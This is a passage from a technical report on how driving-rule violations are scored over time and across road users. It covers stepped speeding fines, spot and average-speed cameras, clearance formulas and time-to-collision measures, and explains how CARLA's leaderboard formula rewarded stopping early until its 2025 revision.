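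Another option is to reuse the exact score as a separate rule further down the list. Placing it at the bottom would break remaining ties, but the car could still go 10 km/h over the limit to keep to its schedule. Placing it directly below the banded rule would restore strict priority. Placing it just above the schedule rule would stop the car from speeding up to save time, while still letting it vary its speed within the band to satisfy the rules in between.

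In the eight-requirement example, the planner uses this room by breaking one requirement further to meet the next. Halder and colleagues did not report whether scores clustered just below the thresholds in their traffic simulations. For driving, the incentive follows from how the bands are defined, but how much it matters in practice is unknown.

### Stepped fines on the Autobahn

German speeding fines give human drivers a similar incentive, because going faster within a bracket doesn't raise the fine. Traxler, Westermaier and Wohlschlegel (2017), in *Bunching on the Autobahn?*, looked for drivers clustered just below the speeds at which the penalty increases. They studied the penalties that applied outside built-up areas before and after a reform in February 2009.

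| Speed above the limit (km/h) | Fine before (€) | Fine after (€) | Penalty points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 15, up to 20 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Over 20, up to 25 | 63.50 | 93.50 | 1 |
| Over 25, up to 30 | 73.50 | 103.50 | 3 |
| Over 30, up to 40 | 98.50 | 143.50 | 3 |
| Over 40, up to 50 | 123.50 | 183.50 | 3, plus a one-month driving ban |

Unlike a planner with strict priorities, a driver weighs the benefit of speed against the chance of a fine. Suppose a driver would like to travel at speed θ, and slowing to a threshold c costs her ½μ(θ − c)², where μ is how strongly she cares. If the penalty rises by Δ at the threshold and the chance of meeting a camera is p, she slows down when

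½μ(θ − c)² < pΔ, or θ − c < √(2pΔ/μ).

Drivers who would like to go slightly faster than the threshold therefore slow down to it, and those who would like to go much faster ignore it. Doubling the step in the fine makes the range of preferred speeds at which drivers slow down 41 percent wider. The formula also predicts that drivers will avoid speeds just above each threshold, where they would pay the higher fine for almost no extra speed.

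Drivers seemed to know the scheme well. In a 2013 survey of about 1,000 people, the median expected fine mostly followed the scheme's steps, and typically about half the respondents placed each threshold correctly. Almost three in four admitted to speeding on motorways, and 85 percent of those said they stayed slightly below a threshold.

Their measured speeds showed a much weaker pattern. The main data were 154,970 tickets from mobile cameras in North Rhine-Westphalia, on stretches with a limit of 100 km/h. Traxler and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the number of tickets at each speed and looked for a surplus at or just below the steps. They found a surplus of 36 percent at the step 25 km/h above the limit and 42 percent at the step 30 km/h above it. Each percentage is the total surplus over two or three neighbouring speeds, divided by the average number of tickets expected at one speed,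 so the surplus at each speed is below a fifth. At the 20 km/h step the estimate was positive but imprecise, and at the steps from 40 km/h upwards there was no surplus.

Police usually ticketed only drivers going at least 16 km/h over the limit, so the researchers also used about 290,000 speeds from traffic counters on single-lane roads. In the counter data, the surplus was 17 percent at the 15 km/h step and a statistically insignificant 5 percent at the 10 km/h step. Drivers did not bunch at the speed limit itself. Neither dataset had the predicted gaps above the steps.

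Traxler and colleagues offer several explanations for the weak response:

- Speedometers can legally show up to 13 percent more than the true speed, so a display of 130 km/h may mean 115.
- Police deduct a tolerance of 3 percent, with rounding, and only about a third of drivers know the exact rule.
- Many drivers may think a speed check unlikely, which makes pΔ small.
- Drivers at very high speeds already risk a ban, so another €50 or €100 matters little to them.

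The 2009 reform suggests that the overall level of the fines mattered more than the position of the steps. The share of all measured cars going more than 20 km/h over the limit fell from 3.0 to 2.3 percent. Tickets just below the 20 km/h step became relatively more common, as the model predicts, while the surplus at the 25 km/h step fell from 39 to 26 percent. This is a before-and-after comparison without a control group, so other changes may have contributed. The result did hold when the researchers matched checks by time, weather and road conditions.

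They also asked whether a fine that rises smoothly with speed would be better. In their rough calculation, a smooth fine makes every attentive driver go 22 km/h slower than he would like. Under stepped fines, the reduction varies. A driver who wants to go exactly at a threshold doesn't slow down at all, while one who wants to go 154 km/h slows by 25 km/h to reach the threshold at a measured 129. But fewer people might understand a smooth fine. In the calculation, a smooth fine is better only if no more than 12 percent of drivers become inattentive as a result.

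A planner can use a complicated formula as easily as a table, so this argument for steps doesn't apply to it. It also doesn't misread its thresholds or choose actions on the chance that they won't be scored. A planner would therefore probably settle at the edge of a band far more reliably than drivers do, but this is an inference that can't be tested with the Autobahn data.

### Cameras at one point and over a whole stretch

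The effect of a fine also depends on where police measure speed. A fixed spot camera measures the excess speed at one place, so a driver who knows where it is can brake there and speed everywhere else. On a 3 km road with a limit of 50 km/h, driving at 60 saves 36 seconds. Slowing to 50 for the 100 m around the camera adds only 1.2 seconds, plus a little for braking and accelerating.

In *Behavioural effects of fixed speed cameras on motorways*, De Pauw, Daniels and colleagues (2014) compared speeds before and after cameras were installed on two Flemish motorways with a limit of 120 km/h. They measured speeds at five points, from 3 km before each camera to 3.8 km after it, and used other locations to correct for general trends. At the cameras, average speed fell by 6.4 km/h and the odds of speeding fell by 80 percent. Speeds hardly changed elsewhere on the stretch. Drivers braked abruptly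 and then sped up again, which researchers call the *kangaroo effect*. Marciano (2015) cites two earlier studies in which the average speed 500 m past a camera was back to its level 500 m before it.

The pattern is weaker where drivers mostly obey the limit anyway. Amancio, Gadda and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Speed Limit Enforcement Cameras on Speed Behavior*, recorded 13 drivers on 116 trips past 16 cameras in Curitiba, Brazil, excluding trips slowed by traffic. The limit was 60 km/h, and the average speed was 50.9 km/h before the camera, 50.2 at it and 51.6 after. The sample is small, and the city's many cameras may have kept speeds even between them.

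Spot cameras still prevent crashes. NYU Tandon's *NYC speed cameras take six months to change driver behavior* cites a 2024 city report that found 14 percent fewer injuries and deaths at camera locations in New York than at control sites. A study by the university's transport centre found that cameras typically take up to six months to become strongly effective.

Average-speed cameras record when a car enters and leaves a stretch of road and divide the distance by the time taken, so braking at the cameras barely helps a speeding driver. SWOV's *How effective are speed cameras and average speed checks?* gives results from two meta-analyses, which pool the findings of many studies.

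| Type of camera | All crashes | Serious and fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Spot | −19% | −21% |
| Average speed | −30% | −56% |

The difference is large, but the two analyses cover different roads, so some of it may come from where authorities installed each type.

A recent evaluation from the Belgian province of Limburg supports the same conclusion. Researchers at Hasselt University used data from 2018 to 2023 to compare municipal roads with average-speed checks to similar roads without them. According to newmobility.news' *Average speed checks in Limburg reduce accidents by 38%* (2025), accidents fell by 38 percent relative to the comparison roads. If towns chose roads after a few years with unusually many accidents, part of that fall would have happened without the checks.

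Drivers could also speed up after the last camera to make up the lost time. A Norwegian evaluation described in Medical Xpress (2015) covered the roads beyond the checked stretches, but there were too few deaths and serious injuries there to draw a conclusion.

Average-speed checks have a blind spot of their own. For a stretch of length S that takes time T, with speed limit L,

∫ (v − L) dt = S − L × T.

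This is the integrated excess without the "max(0, …)", so driving below the limit offsets driving above it. Gemeente Rotselaar's *Motivering automatische snelheidshandhaving* (2026) explains that the municipality fines drivers only if their average speed is more than 6 km/h above the limit. On a 3 km stretch with a limit of 50 km/h, a driver could cover the first kilometre at 80 km/h and avoid a fine by driving the other two at just under 49. If he had to wait 30 seconds at a traffic light along the way, he could drive the whole stretch at 66 without being fined.

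The checks also miss short violations by drivers who never slow down to compensate. The three drives from the start included 2 seconds at 80 km/h, 10 seconds at 55 and a total of 3 seconds at 60. If each driver spends the rest of a minute at exactly 50, the averages are 51.0, 50.8 and 50.5 km/h. None comes close to a fine, although a spot camera in the right place would have recorded the 80.

If police hid speed cameras and kept moving them, a driver who didn't know where the cameras were would risk a fine on every metre driven too fast. The expected penalty would therefore add up over the whole trip, much like a sum over time. This fits the European Commission's (2018) finding that speed enforcement works best when it is unpredictable and difficult to avoid.

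These studies concern people, but a planner's score could have similar loopholes. If the score used speeds at only a few known checkpoints, the best-scoring plan could be to brake for each one and speed in between. If it used average speed, a car that had stopped at a red light could speed afterwards without its average exceeding the limit. Summing the excess speed at every time step closes both loopholes, and a planner, unlike a road authority, needs no cameras to do this.

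## Clearance scores combined over time and over road users

A clearance rule applies separately to every pedestrian and vehicle nearby, so its score has to combine road users as well as moments in time. A speed limit concerns only one car, so its score only has to combine moments in time. Whoever designs a clearance score also has to decide whether passing one person far too close is worse than passing several people slightly too close.

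*Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) defines three levels of clearance score. The first covers one road user at one instant, the second covers that road user over the whole trajectory, and the third covers all road users together. All three are meant to run from 0 to 1.

### The formulas

For pedestrians, the clearance that the rule requires grows with the car's speed v:

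required clearance = d₁ + η₁ × v.

Here d₁ is the clearance required at a standstill, and η₁ sets how much each extra metre per second adds. If d is the actual gap, the score at one instant is

(max(0, d₁ + η₁v − d) / (d₁ + η₁v_max))²,

where v_max is the highest speed the car can reach. The denominator is therefore the largest clearance the rule can ever require. The score for one pedestrian over the whole trajectory is the largest of these values, and the total is

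√(sum of the pedestrians' scores / number of pedestrians).

Clearance from parked vehicles is scored the same way, with its own constants. For moving vehicles, the score at one instant is the average of three squared shortfalls (left, right and front), each divided by the largest clearance the rule can require on that side. Xiao and colleagues then average these scores over time instead of taking the maximum. The total score is again the square root of the mean of these averages over the other vehicles.

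A speed limit L needs only two levels, because it has no road users to combine:

√((1/T) × ∫ (max(0, v − L) / v_max)² dt),

where T is the length of the trajectory. This is the power mean with a power of 2, as in the lane example, with the excess expressed as a fraction of top speed. A minimum speed limit has the same formula, with the shortfall below the limit in place of the excess and the difference between the limit and the car's lowest feasible speed as the denominator.

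Switching from a maximum to an average has a large effect on the total. Suppose the shortfall is half the largest required clearance for 1 second of a 20-second trajectory, on one side of one vehicle. The total is 0.5 if the vehicle is parked and √(0.25 / 3 / 20), or 0.06, if it is moving. A plausible reason for treating them differently is that driving alongside or behind somebody goes on for a while, whereas passing a pedestrian or a parked car is a single event. But averaging makes a near miss with a moving car count for less on a longer trajectory, and the maximum doesn't depend on how long the car stays too close to a pedestrian.

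### Obeying a clearance rule by slowing down

Because the required clearance increases with speed, a car can obey the rule in a narrow space by driving slowly. The following examples use the illustrative constants d₁ = 0.5 m, η₁ = 0.1 s and v_max = 15 m/s. With these values, the required clearance is 0.5 m at a standstill, 1 m at 5 m/s and 2 m at top speed. A car with a gap of 0.8 m obeys the rule at any speed up to 3 m/s.

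Collin, Bilka and colleagues (2020), in *Safety of the Intended Driving Behavior Using Rulebooks*, show why this matters with the example of a car parked in a lane too narrow to pass it with the required clearance. The example has three rules, in this order of priority: keep clear of objects, stay in lane and reach the goal in zero time. The best trajectory under these rules stops behind the parked car forever. Their suggested remedies include a required clearance that depends on speed, which could let the car creep past.

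They also suggest scoring clearance by the fraction of time steps below the minimum. This creates the same incentive to hurry as in the lane rules. A speed-dependent requirement counters this only if the gap is wide enough to be legal at some speed. A gap of 0.4 m is below d₁ and so illegal at any speed, and the duration score still favours hurrying.

In the formula of Xiao and colleagues, driving faster makes the score worse whatever the gap. Because the denominator is fixed, a car that touches a pedestrian at 2 m/s is 0.7 m short and scores (0.7 / 2)² = 0.12, while at 15 m/s it scores 1. If the formula divided by the clearance required at the current speed, both would score 1, and the planner could not lower its score under this rule by braking before an unavoidable impact.

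### One pedestrian or four

Suppose one trajectory passes a single pedestrian 0.5 m too close, and another passes four pedestrians, each 0.2 m too close. Both trajectories leave enough room for all other road users.

| Combination over pedestrians | One at 0.5 m | Four at 0.2 m | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum (m) | 0.5 | 0.2 | Four at 0.2 m |
| Sum (m) | 0.5 | 0.8 | One at 0.5 m |
| Sum of squares (m²) | 0.25 | 0.16 | Four at 0.2 m |

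If violations are summed, three people with violations of 0.2 m each outweigh one person with a violation of 0.5 m. If the violations are squared before summing, it takes seven people, and if only the maximum counts, the 0.5 m violation outweighs any number of 0.2 m violations.

Taking the maximum over people has the same weakness as taking the peak over time. Once the car has passed one pedestrian 0.5 m too close, it can pass any number of others up to 0.5 m too close without changing its score. The plain sum treats five people who each lose 10 cm of clearance as equal to one person who loses 50 cm. But if the required clearance is 1 m, the five still have 90 cm each and are in little danger.

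The sum of squares seems the most reasonable of the three if the danger to each person grows faster than the shortfall. If the square is roughly proportional to the chance of hitting that person, the sum of squares is roughly proportional to the expected number of people hit. But the exact power is a guess, and a power of 1.5 would give the two trajectories almost the same score.

Xiao and colleagues average squares over all the pedestrians in the scene and take the square root. With the illustrative constants and five pedestrians, the trajectory past one pedestrian scores √(0.0625 / 5) = 0.11, and the one past four scores √(0.04 / 5) = 0.09.

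The order of the steps also matters. The method first takes the maximum over time for each pedestrian and then combines the pedestrians' scores, so four people in a group count the same as four people spread along the road. If it instead added up the pedestrians' scores at each instant and then took the maximum over time, four people who were each 0.2 m too close would score 0.8 m in a group but only 0.2 m if spread along the road, because the car would pass them one at a time.

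### Dividing by the number of pedestrians

The division keeps the total between 0 and 1 however many people are present, but it also makes each of them count for less. With the illustrative constants, passing one pedestrian 0.5 m too close gives these totals:

| Pedestrians in the scene | Total score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.125 |
| 25 | 0.05 |

The pedestrian who had too little room is in the same danger in all three scenes. If the planner compares trajectories through one scene, the number of pedestrians doesn't affect the ranking, because it is the same for every trajectory.

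The division matters when a tester compares drives from different places. If a company set 0.1 as the limit for an acceptable clearance score, the same behaviour could fail on a nearly empty street and pass on a crowded one. The division can also change a ranking within one scene if two clearance rules have equal priority. On a street with 25 parked cars and one pedestrian, it would shrink the parked-car score fivefold and leave the pedestrian score unchanged.

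The count has to include everybody in the scene, as it does in the formula. If it included only the people the car passes too close, a second violation could improve the score. The car that passed one pedestrian 0.5 m too close would score 0.25, and passing another 0.2 m too close would lower its score to √(0.0725 / 2) ≈ 0.19. Counting only people within sensor range would cause a milder form of the same problem, because driving past a crowded bus stop at a safe distance would dilute an earlier violation.

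Leaving out the division avoids these problems. The total could then exceed 1, which would matter little for a planner that compares rules strictly in order of priority.

### Two parked cars and two pedestrians

Xiao and colleagues tested eight rules in three simulated scenarios. Pedestrian clearance has the highest priority, lane keeping and comfort share a rank near the bottom, and the minimum speed limit comes last.

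In the second scenario, the car's lane contains two parked vehicles, two pedestrians stand nearby, and another car drives in the same direction in the next lane. The controller first searches for a trajectory that obeys all eight rules and finds none. It then allows violations of the minimum speed rule, which has the lowest rank, and finds a trajectory that slows down and breaks no other rule. If that had failed, it would have allowed violations of rules in the next rank up, then in both ranks together, and so on.

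The researchers also drew a trajectory by hand for the pass/fail test and converted it into one the simulated car could drive. Then they let the controller break the lower-ranked rules on lane keeping, comfort and minimum speed, to see whether it could find a better trajectory.

| Trajectory | Pedestrian clearance | Moving-vehicle clearance | Lane keeping | Minimum speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn by hand | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0 |
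| Controller, may leave its lane | 0 | 0 | 0.124 | 0.111 |
| Controller, stays in lane | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.646 |

The other four rules score zero on all three trajectories. The hand-drawn trajectory ranks last because only it comes too close to a pedestrian. The one that stays in lane ranks first because it breaks only the least important rule.

If the lowest feasible speed is zero, a car would get a minimum-speed score of 0.646 by standing still 42 percent of the time and driving fast enough the rest of the time, or by driving at about a third of the minimum speed throughout. The trajectory that leaves the lane is much faster, with a score equivalent to standing still about 1 percent of the time. Many people would probably prefer this trajectory to the top-ranked one, but under strict priority no gain in speed can justify crossing the line.

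If only one of the two pedestrians had too little room, the pedestrian score of 0.01 means that the shortfall peaked at 1.4 percent of the largest clearance the rule can require, which would be about 3 cm with the illustrative constants. That shortfall hardly matters here, because the hand-drawn trajectory is also worse than either alternative on vehicle clearance and lane keeping.

### Failing a drive because a better one exists

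The pass/fail test accepts a trajectory only if it breaks no rules or the controller can't find a less violating one. This is fairer than a fixed limit on the violation score, which could fail a car for violations that nobody could have avoided. In the first scenario, for example, every trajectory found had to break the minimum speed limit. The hand-drawn one scored 0.682 on that rule and failed because the controller achieved 0.539.

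It would also have failed against 0.681. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the test rejects trajectories over slight differences, which could make the failure rate undesirably high. They propose adding a "provisional pass" verdict that would prompt a closer look. Severity bands would be another remedy, since a trajectory would fail only if an alternative reached a better band.

Slight differences on a high-ranked rule are more troubling. In the third scenario, a pedestrian has just got out of a parked car. The hand-drawn trajectory scored 0.01 on clearance from moving vehicles and 0.025 on lane keeping. The alternative that beat it scored 0 and 0.028, but its minimum-speed score was 0.742, equivalent to standing still for more than half the time. The car would have to hold up everyone behind it to remove a very small clearance violation.

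Applying the priorities strictly gives an even slower result in that scenario, because the best trajectory stops behind the parked car, as in the example by Collin and colleagues. Xiao and colleagues call this undesirable and suggest a rule about reaching the goal, ranked above lane keeping but below the rules on maximum speed and staying in the drivable area.

The test also relies on hindsight, because the controller that searches for better trajectories is given every other road user's future movements, while a car on the road has only what its sensors detect. Xiao and colleagues compared this controller with a second, online controller that had a sensing range of 20 m, after moving the parked vehicles slightly aside in the first two scenarios. On minimum speed, the online controller scored 0.622 against 0.441 in the first scenario and 0.722 against 0.528 in the second. Under the test,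 it would fail in both. A fairer comparison would limit the search to the information available to the car at each moment.

A pass is weaker evidence than a fail. Finding a better trajectory proves that the car could have done better (given foresight), but the search can miss one that exists. The controller penalises the squares of the amounts by which it relaxes its constraints, rather than minimising the violation scores directly. For clearance, those constraints treat the car as larger than it is. They cover its rectangular outline with overlapping disks, because the distance between disks changes smoothly, unlike the distance between rectangles. For a car 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide, three disks stick out about 27 cm on each side. The search may therefore miss a trajectory that squeezes through a gap legally.

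### How long a gap is dangerous, and how dangerous it is

Traffic-safety researchers had already considered how to combine clearance over time. They usually start from the *time-to-collision*, the time until two vehicles would collide if both kept their current speed and course. For a car behind another, it is the gap divided by the difference in speed. A car 24 m behind a slower one and closing at 8 m/s has a time-to-collision of 3 s.

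*Extended time-to-collision measures for road traffic safety assessment* (Minderhoud and Bovy, 2001) proposes two ways to summarise time-to-collision over a whole trajectory. Both need a threshold τ below which the situation counts as dangerous.

| Measure | Formula | In this report's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Time-exposed time-to-collision (TET) | total time with time-to-collision ≤ τ | duration |
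| Time-integrated time-to-collision (TIT) | ∫ (τ − time-to-collision) dt over that time | integrated excess |

The excess is how many seconds the time-to-collision falls below τ, so TIT is measured in seconds squared. The two researchers wanted to compare traffic with and without driver-support systems. In their application, some designs of intelligent cruise control scored as more dangerous than driving without them.

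TET and TIT can disagree about two drivers who start and finish in the same position. Each driver starts 24 m behind a slower car and is closing at 8 m/s. The early braker immediately brakes at 1.5 m/s². The late braker keeps closing at 8 m/s for 2 seconds, until the gap is 8 m, and then brakes at 6 m/s². Both end up 2.7 m behind the slower car and travelling at its speed.

| | Early braker | Late braker |
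|---|---|---|
| Smallest time-to-collision (s) | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| TET with τ = 3 s (s) | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| TIT with τ = 3 s (s²) | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| TET with τ = 2 s (s) | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| TIT with τ = 2 s (s²) | 0.1 | 1.5 |

With a threshold of 3 s, TET favours the late braker, who spends less time in danger. TIT favours the early braker, which is surely right, since the late braker would have hit the other car after one more second of inattention. With a threshold of 2 s, both measures favour the early braker, because much of the early braker's approach no longer counts as dangerous. TET depends more on the threshold because a time-to-collision of 2.9 s adds as much to it as one of 0.9 s.

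Neither threshold is obviously wrong. *Criticality Metrics* (Westhofen, 2026), a catalogue of measures for judging dangerous traffic situations, lists published time-to-collision thresholds from 1 to 3 s, but none for how much TET or TIT is too much. Westhofen rates TIT as more valid than TET because TET records only whether time-to-collision is below the threshold at each moment. Westhofen also notes that both methods work for any measure with a threshold, so an engineer could apply them to clearance in metres.

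The smallest time-to-collision, which corresponds to the peak, ranks the two drivers sensibly, but *Acceleration Based Collision Criticality Metric for Holistic Online Safety Assessment* notes that this minimum occurs after the most critical part of a situation is over. The early braker, for example, must at first brake at 1.3 m/s² or more to avoid a collision. When his time-to-collision is smallest, 3.4 s later, he needs only 0.75 m/s².

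### The evidence from crashes

A good measure of danger should be higher before crashes than in ordinary traffic. This is hard to check because crashes are rare and seldom filmed from start to finish.

Shi, Wong and colleagues (2018), in *Key risk indicators for accident assessment conditioned on pre-crash vehicle trajectory*, did so for a real chain collision. They extracted the vehicles' movements from surveillance footage and compared seven measures on traffic before the crash and on traffic at other times and places. TIT did better at identifying the risky conditions before the crash. A second measure, based on whether avoiding a collision would require harder braking than the vehicle is capable of, helped identify the most severe cases. Results from another crash agreed closely.

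This supports counting both the length and the depth of a violation, but two crashes can't show how much a given rise in TIT raises the chance of a crash. Shi and colleagues also found that the exact thresholds mattered little for their combined measure, though the example of the two braking drivers shows that they can matter a lot for TET in some situations.

Some researchers accept a weaker test. Under U.S. Department of Transportation guidance on simulated junctions, a measure should rank different designs in roughly the same order as a study of real traffic conflicts would, but it doesn't have to predict the number of crashes at a particular junction. A measure could pass that test and still be a poor guide to single manoeuvres, which are what a planner has to compare.

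*Driving risk emerges from the required two-dimensional joint evasive acceleration* (2026) measures danger by the smallest change in the vehicles' relative motion, in any direction, that would still avoid a collision. Its tests cover 658 reconstructed crashes, far more than the earlier work, and 44,180 potential conflicts from recorded traffic. If braking is the only way to avoid a collision, the early braker never needs more than 1.3 m/s² and the late braker needs 4 m/s², so a measure of this kind separates them without a threshold on time-to-collision.

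## Infraction counts in the CARLA driving score

CARLA is an open-source driving simulator whose public leaderboard gives each driving model a single score for a whole route. The score depends on the number and kinds of infractions the model commits, but mostly not on how long each one lasts or how severe it is. In March 2025, CARLA changed the formula because teams had found that their cars scored higher by stopping partway through the route.

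### Completion times a penalty

The score for a route is

driving score = route completion × infraction penalty.

Route completion is the percentage of the route's length that the car covers. The penalty starts at 1. Under the older formula, which CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* sets out, each infraction multiplies the penalty by a fixed factor:

- 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian
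- 0.6 for hitting another vehicle
- 0.65 for hitting a static object
- 0.7 for running a red light, failing to yield to an emergency vehicle, or being stuck in a traffic scenario for four minutes
- 0.8 for running a stop sign

A car that finishes its route but hits a pedestrian and runs a red light scores 100 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 35. The leaderboard averages the scores over all routes.

Driving too slowly is the only infraction on the list whose penalty depends on the size of the violation. At each quarter of the route, the car can receive a penalty factor as low as 0.7 if it has been much slower than nearby traffic. There is no infraction for exceeding the speed limit.

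Off-road driving has no fixed factor either, because CARLA reduces the penalty multiplier by the share of the route driven off-road. A car that finishes a 10 km route with 1 km off-road scores 90, the same as if it had stopped after 9 km. The off-road kilometre just doesn't count, so a car can cut across a pavement without further penalty if it hits nobody and stays within 30 m of its route. Since the reduction depends on distance, the car at least can't shrink it by going faster.

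Apart from these two rules, the penalty is equivalent to a weighted count of episodes. Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum, in which running a red light adds 0.36 and hitting a pedestrian adds 0.69. Hitting a pedestrian therefore counts about as much as running two red lights.

### Why stopping early paid off

Suppose a car runs one red light per kilometre on a 10 km route. It scores 100 × 0.7¹⁰ = 2.8 if it finishes the route, but 30 × 0.7³ = 10.3 if it stops after 3 km. Driving a fourth kilometre would raise its completion by a third, from 30 to 40 percent, but the extra red light would multiply the total by 0.7, lowering the score to 9.6.

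Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, worked out when this happens in general. They define an *infraction coefficient*, the average penalty per kilometre:

I = 0.5^(CP/d) × 0.6^(CV/d) × 0.65^(CL/d) × 0.7^((RL + SI + ST)/d) × 0.8^(YE/d).

Here d is the distance driven in kilometres and the letters are counts: collisions with pedestrians (CP), vehicles (CV) and static layout (CL), red lights (RL), stop signs (SI), scenario timeouts (ST) and failures to yield to emergency vehicles (YE). (CARLA's own page has the factors for stop signs and emergency vehicles the other way round.)

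If the car keeps up this rate and stops after a fraction x of a route of L kilometres, its expected score is

100x × I^(xL).

The slope of this curve is zero at x = −1/(L × ln I). Stopping early pays if that value is below 1, which means

I < e^(−1/L).

The threshold is 0.907 for L = 10.295 km, the length that Zimmerlin and colleagues used. It rises with route length and would be 0.922 at 12.39 km, the average for CARLA's public validation routes.

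Stopping early raises the driving score if finishing the route would bring the penalty below 1/e, or about 0.37. Two collisions with vehicles are enough (0.6² = 0.36). The best stopping distance is −1/ln I kilometres, however long the route is.

Zimmerlin and colleagues estimated a coefficient of 0.43 for their model, TransFuser++, which learned to drive by imitating a rule-based program called PDM-Lite. At that value, stopping after 1.18 km gave the highest expected score, 4.2, compared with 0.02 for finishing the route. For the leaderboard, they set the car's target speed to zero after 1.5 km. CARLA ends a route when a car has done nothing for 180 seconds and keeps the score earned up to then. A car that stops this early on a 10 km route also never reaches the first check for slow driving.

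They then tested the effect on the validation routes, using a version that stopped after one kilometre. The last column shows their proposed replacement, the *normalised driving score*, which multiplies route completion by the infraction coefficient instead of the total penalty.

| Model | Stops after 1 km | Completion (%) | Driving score | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++, trained on all towns | No | 68.53 | 0.96 | 4.94 |
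| TransFuser++, trained on all towns | Yes | 11.47 | 5.10 | 2.27 |
| TransFuser++, test town withheld | No | 50.20 | 1.08 | 2.12 |
| TransFuser++, test town withheld | Yes | 10.91 | 3.73 | 1.30 |
| PDM-Lite | No | 92.35 | 40.20 | 61.55 |

Stopping multiplied the official score by 5.3 for the first model and by 3.5 for the second, without improving the driving. The measured scores with stopping, 3.73 and 5.10, are close to the predicted 4.2. Without stopping, the models scored much higher than the predicted 0.02, probably because they often got stuck before the end of the route and because a few routes with few infractions can raise the average.

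The winner of the sensor track in CARLA's 2024 challenge also stopped on purpose. Renz, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CarLLaVA*, tried four distances on the official server:

| Stops after (m) | Driving score |
|---|---|
| 1300 | 3.93 |
| 1800 | 4.49 |
| 2100 | 6.87 |
| 2400 | 6.35 |

The car stopped only once it was steering almost straight, to avoid parking in a junction where others might hit it. With a stopping distance of 1300 m, the winning model would have lost to the runner-up, which scored 5.18. Most of these scores come from single runs, though, and repeated submissions at 2100 m scored between 5.3 and 6.8. The averages at 2100 and 2400 m were nearly equal, at 5.87 and 5.8.

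No entry that Zimmerlin and colleagues list completed more than about 18 percent of the test routes. They conclude that all the good entries stopped early, "either explicitly or implicitly". The word "implicitly" matters because a car that gets stuck after a crash also avoids further infractions, so low completion alone can't show what a team intended.

### The formula in Leaderboard 2.1

CARLA gave early stopping as its reason for introducing version 2.1 in March 2025. The routes and scenarios stayed the same, but the penalty is now

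1 / (1 + weighted number of infractions).

CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* describes this as the latest version and lists the weights.

| Infraction | Factor in 2.0 | Weight in 2.1 | Penalty for a single infraction in 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Hitting a vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Hitting a static object | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
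| Red light, failure to yield to an emergency vehicle, or timeout | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

The slow-driving weight is now at most 0.4, and the treatment of off-road driving hasn't changed. A single infraction costs almost exactly what it did before, so what has changed is how several infractions combine. For the car that runs one red light per kilometre, the two formulas give these scores:

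| Distance driven (km) | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0 | 7.1 |
| 2 | 9.8 | 11.1 |
| 3 | 10.3 | 13.6 |
| 5 | 8.4 | 16.7 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 20.0 |

At a steady rate of infractions, the new formula never rewards stopping. Let k be the weighted number of infractions per kilometre and s the distance driven. The score is

(100/L) × s / (1 + ks) = (100/L) × 1 / (1/s + k).

As s grows, 1/s shrinks and the score rises, whatever the value of k. The expected score also rises if infractions occur randomly at a constant average rate, because none of CARLA's weights exceeds 1. If the only infractions are pedestrian collisions, at an average of m per kilometre, the expected score is 100 × (1 − e^(−ms)) / (mL), which increases with s.

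The argument depends on infractions occurring at a steady rate. Suppose a car has driven 6 km of a 10 km route without an infraction. It scores 60 if it stops there, but 100 / 1.7 = 58.8 if it goes on, hits one vehicle and finishes. A car can therefore still score higher by stopping if it can tell that the road ahead is much more dangerous than the road behind it.

A model that crashes often also gains very little by continuing. Koran, Sinodinos and colleagues (2026) measured 1.65 collisions per kilometre for TransFuser++ in *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets*. The model completed an average of 39 percent of the validation routes. If every collision is with a vehicle and there are no other infractions, the formula gives about 5.9 points at 39 percent completion and 6.5 at the finish. Driving the remaining 7.5 km would add about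 12 collisions and raise the score by 0.6 points.

### Repeated infractions and light scrapes

Under CARLA's new penalty, each further infraction lowers the score by less than the one before. CARLA describes the penalty as linear, but only the denominator is. On a completed route, running one red light lowers the score by 28.6 points, a second by another 15.9 and a third by another 10.1. After ten collisions with vehicles, running a red light lowers the score from 12.5 to 11.9.

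Under the old formula, each red light also took fewer points than the one before, with the first three taking 30, 21 and 14.7. But each took the same 30 percent of the remaining score, while under the new formula the eleventh takes only 7 percent. A truly linear penalty that subtracted 0.4 per red light would reach zero at the third one, and later infractions could not lower the score any further.

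Each repeated infraction on a route lowers the score by less than the one before, so both formulas give higher scores to cars whose infractions are concentrated on a few routes. Suppose two cars each complete ten routes and run ten red lights in total.

| | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One red light on every route | 70.0 | 71.4 |
| Ten red lights on one route, none on the others | 90.3 | 92.0 |

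The averages differ by about 20 points for the same number of infractions. This difference can be justified if the bad route reflects one unusual failure that engineers can fix, but the average is misleading as a measure of how often the car endangers people.

Under both versions, running three red lights lowers the score more than hitting a pedestrian, and in 2.1 running four stop signs lowers it as much as hitting one pedestrian. Because the penalty is multiplied by route completion, progress can also outweigh a collision. A car that waits at a blocked road after 40 percent of its route scores 40, while one that pushes through, hits a pedestrian and finishes scores 50. A rulebook that puts avoiding collisions above progress would rank the waiting car higher.

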